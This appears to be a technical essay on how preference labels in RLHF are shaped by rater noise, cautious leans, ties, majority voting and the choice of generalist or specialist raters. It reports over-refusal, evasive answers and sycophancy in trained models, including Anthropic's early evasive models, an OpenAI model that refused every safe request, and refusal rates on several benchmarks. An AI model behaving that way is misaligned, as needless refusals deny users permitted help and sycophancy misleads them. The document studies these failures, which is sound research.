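With random flips, the share of labels favoring the fuller response is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. That response still ranks first, but the developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure of the order.

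Raters who lean towards caution favour the cautious response by an extra unit of log-odds, perhaps because recommending a doctor is unlikely to get anyone into trouble. If all raters do this, the difference falls from 0.85 to −0.15 and the cautious response ranks higher. Collecting more labels would then make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

About 84% of the raters would have to lean this way to reverse the order. On a closer pair, where informed judges favour the fuller response by only 55% to 45%, about 21% would be enough. A shared lean is therefore most likely to reverse the order when the two responses are similar in quality.

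A developer who knows how often raters make random errors can correct for them. If *ε* is the error rate, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

In the example, (0.62 − 0.20)/0.60 recovers the original 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a training method that makes an equivalent correction, and says that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. At an error rate of 50%, the labels are coin flips and the correction is impossible. If the developer applied the 20% correction to raters who all lean towards caution, the result would move from 46% to 44%, which is further from the truth.

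Real errors aren't spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters typically disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. An average error rate of 20% could consist of 10% on three-quarters of the prompts and 50% on the rest, where the labels would be worthless. For a generalist, that last quarter would probably include many of the specialist questions.

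### How training enlarges a small lean

When the developer trains the chatbot to earn higher scores, it usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worked out what this does to a small shift in the labels. They were concerned with raters who work under stress, but the arithmetic is the same for any lean. If a lean raises the share of raters who choose a response from 50% to 53%, the difference in reward rises by about 0.12. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving that response by

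$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

where Δ*r* is the change in the reward difference and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds rise 3.3 times. A response that the chatbot would otherwise have given half the time then appears 77% of the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed a hypothesis but did not measure any raters. There is more evidence on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that light training increases sycophancy if agreeing responses earn higher rewards on average than responses that correct the user. Under heavier training, the responses with the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections earn more on average. Training has little effect if the chatbot already gives the same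 kind of response nearly every time.

In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. The first part of their proof applies to any measurable behaviour in a response, so it covers evasiveness as well as agreement. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A developer would have to notice needless caution before they could penalise it in the same way.

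### What ties and middle scores do

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties, so developers often leave them out. Anthropic excluded ties and the weakest preferences from its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and weighted all remaining comparisons equally.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) points out that leaving out ties can distort how strongly people seem to prefer one response. Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose A, 10 choose B and 50 call a tie. Without the ties, A wins 80% of the time and its reward is 1.39 higher than B's. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, A wins 65% of the time and its reward is only 0.62 higher.

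Which figure is better depends on why the raters called a tie. If those 50 raters compared the responses carefully and found them equally good, leaving them out more than doubles the difference in reward. If they called a tie because they didn't understand the subject, it makes sense to leave them out, since the other 50 probably know more.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes models that treat a tie as a sign that two responses deserve similar rewards. This works well for real ties. But if a generalist marks a safe dose and a dangerous one as tied because she can't tell them apart, the model will learn that they are about equally good. An "I can't judge this" button would let the developer treat these ties differently from real ones.

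Middle scores also shrink the differences between responses. Suppose one response deserves a 5 and another a 2, but two of three raters give both a 3 to be safe. The averages are 3.67 and 2.67, so a gap of three points becomes one. The order is still right, but a smaller bias can now reverse it. If all three raters added 1.5 points to the worse response for being longer, it would win.

### Evasive answers at Anthropic

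Anthropic's early work is the clearest case of a model learning a safe default. To collect data on harmlessness, the company asked crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful behaviour and to choose the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The other response counted as the better one. Many of the models Anthropic trained on these labels gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

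The 2022 paper attributes the problem to how Anthropic collected the data. A response such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and was easier to learn than being helpful. Crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful response, so their conversations became more harmful as they went on. After the first turn, the data contained no examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

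Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. They gave crowdworkers new instructions to prefer a response that explained its objections over one that avoided the subject if the two were equally harmless. Their new model was "virtually never evasive".

The new instructions to raters applied only to the comparisons that ranked finished models, so they could not have fixed the model. Bai and colleagues trained the new model to be harmless using labels from an AI system that followed written principles, and used human labels only for helpfulness. They used the older human labels on harmlessness to train a separate model for comparison, which remained evasive.

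The new instructions seem to have affected the rankings. Crowdworkers still rated the comparison model more harmless than a model trained only to be helpful, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier paper, and its score fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers were now marking it down for being evasive. But Anthropic had also switched from Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork to workers from Surge AI, so the instructions may not explain the whole change.

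This case shows that cautious labels can produce a cautious model, but not that covering many subjects made the raters cautious. The crowdworkers could discuss any topic, so their coverage was broad, but Anthropic had no group with narrow coverage to compare them with. A specialist who had to pick the more harmful response would probably also have passed over the refusal. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data at one stage, so a few people's habits could have had a large effect.

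### OpenAI's model that refused everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model trained by OpenAI came to refuse every safe request in its evaluation. For each prompt, annotators collected four responses and scored them from 1 to 7. The prompts included harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and safe requests on sensitive subjects, which it should answer.

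OpenAI told annotators to collect varied responses, but didn't specify how often the responses to a safe request should include a refusal. Only a third of safe requests had a refusal among their responses. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. These safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

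An annotator could have scored every response correctly and the model would still have learned to refuse. Checking the labels one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because what was missing was low-scoring refusals. OpenAI fixed the data by adding a refusal to every safe request and trained a second model, which it compared with two others:

| Safety training | Safe requests not refused | Responses without disallowed content |
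|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness labels | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety labels, after the fix | 84.7% | 100% |
| Written rules, applied by an AI system | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The rules broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements about a response, such as whether it contained a short apology or criticised the user. An AI system judged each one, and the results went directly into the reward. The model trained on human labels was the safest of the three, but it refused about 15% of safe requests.

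Mu and colleagues also blame vague instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own biases. In one experiment, some annotators judging responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. They may have thought this was the responsible choice, and most people around them might have agreed.

People differ about how a model should refuse, even when instructions aren't vague. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between MultiPref's raters by cause and found that 20% involved a choice between two kinds of refusal.

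The annotators who produced the human safety labels knew OpenAI's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months, so they were closer to specialists in this task. The model trained on their labels was still too cautious, so this case is poor evidence that breadth causes deference.

### Needless refusals in 2026

Chatbots now seldom refuse harmless questions just because they contain an alarming word. XSTest is a set of such questions, for example "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. OpenAI's 2024 model trained with human safety labels refused 4.5% of the XSTest questions that its researchers used. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, including one from August 2025. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest questions.

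But the same six models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, another set of requests that look unsafe but aren't. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that three leading models refused more than half of the biology prompts written as legitimate research requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline prompts, so its refusals didn't follow the level of risk.

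Models acting as agents have a similar bias. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether they would go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Whether this is too cautious depends on the stakes, since a wrong payment can cost far more than a delay.

Developers may refuse some biology requests on purpose because they fear biological weapons, and they also use AI feedback and separate filters, so these refusals are not evidence of timid raters. On another set of prompts, OR-Bench-Hard, Jordan found that most refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5 came from a separate classifier that blocks requests. Preference labels can't change what such a filter does unless the developer trains the filter on them.

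### Answers without an opinion

Some raters give answers without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. One rater saw the same exchange three times, in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two nearly identical requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and scored one 100 for harm and the other 0.

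Pooling more raters wouldn't fix this, because the inconsistent ones also tended to give lower harm scores, averaging 13 points out of 100 below consistent raters. This is why removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The inconsistent raters were therefore more permissive, the opposite of what we would expect if people without firm views always chose the cautious answer. Random answers might explain part of this, because someone who picks scores at random will average about 50, which is too low for a dangerous request.

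It is also unclear whether removing these raters improves the labels, since a consistency filter keeps anyone who always chooses the cautious answer. The right test would compare both sets of verdicts with careful specialist judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

They also found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or nothing about who would be inconsistent, so a company can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when it hires. It would do better to repeat a few items in each rater's queue, which would also show whether the rater becomes less consistent on unfamiliar subjects.

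### Split preferences that look clear

Disagreement among raters could warn a developer that a question is contested or that some raters don't know the subject. Standard reward models mostly lose this warning. Zhang and colleagues trained several on majority labels and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, where raters score responses from 1 to 5, one reward model gave these average differences between the two responses:

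| What the raters thought | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| They were strongly split | 1.34 |
| Most called a tie | 0.86 |

The model was almost as decisive when raters were strongly split as when they agreed. Using every rater's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

Majority labels are one reason a reward model can overstate a preference, because they record a three-to-two vote and a unanimous vote for answer A as the same win. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to answer B, so A's reward should be 0.41 higher. The majority of five randomly chosen people will favour A 68% of the time. A reward model trained on many of these majority labels would learn a difference of 0.77, nearly twice as large. Training on that reward would push the chatbot strongly towards an answer that 40% of people like less.

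Choosing a single winner can also hide that several answers are fine. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. When the researchers counted every response that at least two people accepted, instead of only the winner, the overall ranking changed.

Zhang and colleagues developed reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range for contested responses. These models were better at distinguishing split preferences from clear ones, but they can learn about disagreement only if raters record it. If everyone chooses the answer they expect the majority to choose, a contested question gets unanimous labels, and the models will predict narrow ranges for its responses.

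### Training on expert and crowd labels

The most direct way to test whether annotators' expertise affects the trained model would be to train two reward models on the same items, one with experts' labels and the other with crowdworkers'. MultiPref has both sets of labels, but Zhang and colleagues pooled them for training, and Jha didn't train a reward model on either.

Snow and colleagues came closest when they trained systems to rate the emotion in headlines. The systems usually did better when trained on crowdworkers' ratings than on a single expert's, but rating how sad a headline is takes no special training.

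A researcher could use MultiPref to test both reward models on pairs in which one response is correct and the other is longer, more confident and wrong. If the model trained on experts' labels favoured the correct response more often, it would have learned some of what the experts know. To study breadth, the researcher would also have to group the experts by how many subjects they had rated.

I expect models trained on the two groups' labels to differ less in how often they give long answers. In MultiPref, crowdworkers chose the longer response roughly 68% of the time and experts roughly 66%, which correspond to reward differences of 0.75 and 0.66. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give a long or a short answer, and only length affects the reward. With a penalty of 0.1, ideal training on either group's labels would make it choose the long answer more than 99.8% of the time. Replacing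 crowdworkers with experts would barely change this, so the developer would have to correct for length directly.

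## How to divide rating work between generalists and specialists

Each of the four views suggests a different way to organise the work. If breadth causes deference, a developer should give each rater fewer subjects. If checking rules cause it, the developer should reward raters for admitting doubt. If pooled judgement is good enough, the developer should pay for more generalists. If AI can supply the missing knowledge, people need only check the items that AI gets wrong. A developer can also combine these approaches. For example, when a generalist admits that she can't judge a question about chemotherapy, the developer can send it to an oncologist.

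### Paying raters to admit doubt

The simplest change is to let raters say that they can't judge an item. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering this option without penalising raters who use it, and tracking how often they do. Avoiding a penalty takes some care, because raters who are paid per label lose money when they skip, but if skips earned full pay, raters could skip everything.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, found a payment rule that deals with this. It relies on hidden test questions and a threshold, *T*, which is the confidence below which the developer wants raters to skip. A rater who gets any test question wrong receives no bonus. Otherwise,

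$$\text{bonus} = \text{maximum bonus} \times T^{\,\text{number of test questions skipped}}$$

Suppose the maximum payment is $1 and *T* is 0.75. A rater has answered four of five test questions correctly and is 60% sure of the fifth. Answering it earns her 60 cents on average, while skipping it earns her 75 cents, so she should skip. If she were 90% sure, she would do better to answer.

Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that makes honest skipping the best strategy and pays the minimum to people whose attempted answers are all wrong. They also proved that no rule can encourage honest skipping if it pays only the minimum to someone who skips everything, so the developer has to spend something on skipped items. In the example, a rater who skipped all five items would get 24 cents.

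They tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech. Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted. Their majority votes were also usually more accurate, often with at most half the errors, at a similar or lower cost. However, the comparison group couldn't skip and earned a fixed amount per correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show what the skip option would achieve without the new bonus.

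The rule also punishes raters for mistakes in the answer key. A cardiologist who answers twenty test questions correctly loses her whole bonus if the key is wrong on one of them. The rule also relies on raters knowing when they are unsure. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews research finding that annotators' confidence reports are usually reliable, but that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves. For example, a generalist who doesn't realise that two drugs interact has no reason to skip a question that depends on it.

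Letting raters skip questions removes poor labels but doesn't supply good ones. Unless skipped questions go to a second queue for someone else to label, the training data will lose many of its specialist questions. A no-skip rule like Google's keeps those questions in the data but produces unreliable labels for them.

### HelpSteer3's specialist pools

The second queue could go to raters who know the subject. The chipmaker NVIDIA used this arrangement for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters for science and engineering needed a relevant degree, raters for code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters for 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. A general pool with lower entry requirements rated everything else. Three to five people judged each comparison, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify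 their choice. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

The table shows how closely the raters agreed, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It also shows how often reward models trained on each pool's labels ranked correct responses above incorrect ones in two tests.

| Training labels | Comparisons | Agreement | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
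| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and engineering | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | not given | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four | 40,476 | 0.890 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Raters in the general pool agreed with each other about as closely as the science and code specialists did, but Wang and colleagues measured this agreement after heavy filtering. For each comparison, they kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. Suppose three raters slightly prefer response A and two strongly prefer B because they noticed a wrong formula in A. The filter removes the ratings from the two who noticed the error, and the remaining three show good agreement. The figures therefore can't show whether generalists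 conformed more than specialists before filtering.

The science labels did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each specialist label may have been more useful, but reward models often gain little from extra data after a certain point, and the pools rated different prompts. A proper test would give both pools the same science questions. HelpSteer3 also doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because a science rater could still cover several sciences.

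### Predicting which items need a person

Even within a subject, many items are easy enough for a generalist or an AI system. Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) predicts which comparisons would gain most from human labels and leaves the rest to AI. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed another method at Microsoft, which works like this:

1. An AI model labels every pair of responses, following written instructions.
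2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the reward of the response the AI rejected from the reward of the one it chose. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern. A difference near zero or below means that the pair is hard or the label is probably wrong.
4. The developer reverses the labels with the most negative differences without asking anyone. People then label pairs from the next part of the list.
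5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, which it counts several times over, and on the AI labels that fit best. It leaves out the doubtful ones.
6. It repeats the last three steps for several rounds, then uses the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels.

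These results probably overstate how well the method works. Xu and colleagues thought many of the original human labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They then used the altered labels both as the correct answers and as the human raters' answers. Reversing the labels did improve the trained chatbots, according to an AI judge. But it also made the "human" labels fit what a reward model can learn, and it could have reversed a correct label from a rater who noticed an unusual error.

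The method could route items from generalists to specialists if generalists supplied the first labels. It would then miss errors that the generalists share, such as preferring the longer medical answer, because those labels would fit the pattern and the items would never reach a specialist. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the best-fitting labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. A developer worried about deference should send specialists a larger random sample of the items that look easy.

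Another approach is to look for labels that conflict with trusted ones. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each label harms a reward model's performance on a separate set of trusted comparisons. In a survey, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. If specialists provided the trusted set, this method could find errors that all the generalists share.

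Later work has refined how to spend the human labels:

- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) finds human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and shows them to the AI labellers as examples, so each human label gets used many times.
- *ACT as Human* (2025) has an AI critic choose which labels people should check. It recommends checking a share equal to the AI's error rate plus a buffer. A buffer of 10% nearly made up for the critic's mistakes in four of six datasets.
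- Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give more human labels to people whose preferences AI predicts badly. In simulations, human labels on 20% of comparisons recovered 75% to 86% of what a model lost by training only on AI labels.
- *JABER* (2026) starts with an existing label and chooses the next check on it, allowing for biases that the checkers share.

Routing helps less when the human raters aren't much more accurate than the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the more accurate source. Their raters were generalists about as accurate as the AI, whereas Xu and colleagues' simulated raters were always right by definition.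 Specialists' accuracy would fall between the two, so routing should help most where specialists are far more accurate than the first labeller.

### Splitting one judgement into several

A developer can also divide the rating of a single item into several questions. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a Meta benchmark of responses to prompts with images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked raters three questions about general prompts: whether the first response was correct, whether the second was, and which was better overall. If only one response was correct, it was labeled the better one. The overall preference was used only if both were correct or both were wrong.

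The same people answered all three questions, but a developer could follow Coyne's proposal and give the first two to a specialist and the third to a generalist. This would settle the trade-off he left open, because a better tone could never make up for a wrong dose. It would also save money, since the generalist wouldn't have to rate pairs already decided on correctness.

A written rubric turns the specialist's judgement into checks that a generalist can perform. For a question about chemotherapy, an oncologist might write "gives a dose between these two values" and "says to lower it for kidney damage". Suppose writing the rubric takes her an hour, at a cost of $250. A generalist paid $15 an hour needs five minutes to apply it to each response, which costs $1.25. The oncologist would need 15 minutes to judge each response herself, which would cost $62.50. The rubric is cheaper overall if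 there are at least five responses to the same question.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using concrete rubrics with examples, and specific terms such as "accurate" or "complete" instead of "high quality". In Multimodal RewardBench, telling raters to look for major errors and omissions raised unanimous agreement about correctness from 61% to 75%, though perhaps only because the raters ignored more small errors.

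Some checks are much easier than others to delegate to generalists. *CleanPatrick* (2025) compared medical crowdworkers with practising dermatologists on three checks used to clean an image collection. The two groups agreed on 96% of images when looking for off-topic pictures and near duplicates, but on only 67% when looking for wrong labels. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another about wrong labels, so some of those cases were hard even for specialists.

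A rubric can also omit flaws its writer didn't expect. For maths and for 30 college subjects, Yasunaga and colleagues collected responses whose final answers matched the answer key, and asked experts to check the reasoning. They discarded 40% because the experts found flaws. A generalist with only the key would have passed them all. A longer rubric would cover some of these flaws, but sixteen generalists who follow the same rubric will all miss the ones it omits, so pooling their answers won't help.

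Having AI write the checks is cheaper but riskier. Shi and colleagues had Google's Gemini divide tasks into smaller questions, suggest answers to those it was confident about and leave the rest to raters. On items that Gemini alone got wrong, raters with its help were 21.8% accurate, compared with 36.2% for raters without it. In one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers, so raters had little to do except approve them.

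### What a specialist label costs

Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour. Shi and colleagues paid online raters $15 for a session they estimated would take an hour. At those rates, a label that takes 15 minutes costs $62.50 from a specialist and $3.75 from a generalist, so one specialist label costs more than 16 generalist labels.

Suppose each generalist is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of 16, with a coin toss to settle ties, is right 88.7% of the time. That beats a specialist who is right 80% of the time. But suppose that on some share of items, *s*, they all follow the same cue, which is also right 65% of the time. The specialist becomes the better purchase when

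$$s > \frac{\text{accuracy of independent panel} - \text{accuracy of specialist}}{\text{accuracy of independent panel} - \text{accuracy of one generalist}}$$

Here that is (88.7 − 80)/(88.7 − 65), or about 37% of items.

The cost of a generalist label also includes checking it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) rejected 49.2% of its crowdworkers' submissions after manual review, mostly for careless or dishonest work. If rejected work and reviewers' time doubled the cost of each usable label, the developer could afford only eight generalist labels. The table shows how much shared error would make the specialist the better choice.

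| Specialist is right | Against 16 generalist labels | Against 8 generalist labels |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% of items | 33% of items |
| 80% | 37% of items | none needed |
| 85% | 16% of items | none needed |
| 90% | none needed | none needed |

Developers would usually spread the money over more comparisons instead of buying 16 labels for one, which changes the calculation. When errors are random and preferences are close, the information in a label is roughly proportional to (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the rater's accuracy. That gives 0.36 for the specialist and 0.09 for the generalist, so a specialist label carries about as much information as four generalist labels but costs as much as 16. For ordinary items, generalists therefore provide about four times as much information for the same money.

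The result reverses on deceptive items, where generalists are wrong more often than right, so their labels aren't worth buying at any price. Replacing the generalists with a large panel of AI judges may not help either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can make such a panel worth only a few independent votes.

A developer can find out which case applies by having specialists label a random sample from each subject. At these rates, 200 labels would cost $12,500. If the generalists' majority matches the specialists on tax questions but not on drug interactions, only the drug questions need to go to specialists. The sample might also show that the specialists aren't worth their price. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), people with an average of 22 months' experience of satellite images marked objects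 no more accurately than people without such training.

### What narrow specialisation costs

Dividing the work into narrower subjects leaves fewer people to check one another. With 30 subjects and three raters per item, a developer needs at least 90 specialists if nobody covers two subjects. If it hires only that many, the same three people judge every item in a subject, and if two of them share a habit, they outvote the third whenever it affects their ratings.

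Specialists may also share habits from their training. In the satellite study, giving experienced annotators double weight made the group overestimate the size of objects even more. The paper suggests they were overconfident about spotting faint features. Adding a few generalists or specialists from a neighbouring field could expose such habits, though the developer would then need someone to settle disagreements.

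Some items also don't fit in a single pool. HelpSteer3, for instance, kept its code and language pools separate, so it has no coding questions in languages other than English, though real users ask them. A question about chemotherapy during pregnancy might need both an oncologist and an obstetrician, and each could defer to the other on the part that matters most. Sending it to both would double the cost, and the developer would still have to combine their answers.

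Specialists' professional norms can also cause problems. Wang and colleagues told HelpSteer3's code raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, as a software team might. The reward model trained only on their labels chose the correct solution 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding questions, while the one trained on general labels did so 59.5% of the time. On RM-Bench's hard items, where the wrong response is longer or better formatted, the code model scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing, and the general model scored 67.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that the coding tests reward only correct solutions, while real programmers also need readable ones. Still, hiring specialists doesn't guarantee that a reward model will score correct responses above longer or better formatted wrong ones.

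Finally, the developer has to combine labels from pools with different standards. The reward model trained on all four HelpSteer3 pools did worse on RM-Bench and JudgeBench than either the English model or the non-English model. Response length affected the English model's accuracy much more. When the wrong response was long instead of short, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the non-English model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different vendors managed the two groups of raters, so training and instructions may explain some of this difference. A reward model that writes a critique before giving a score did better with the mixed labels, reaching 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, but each score took more than 100 times as much computing.
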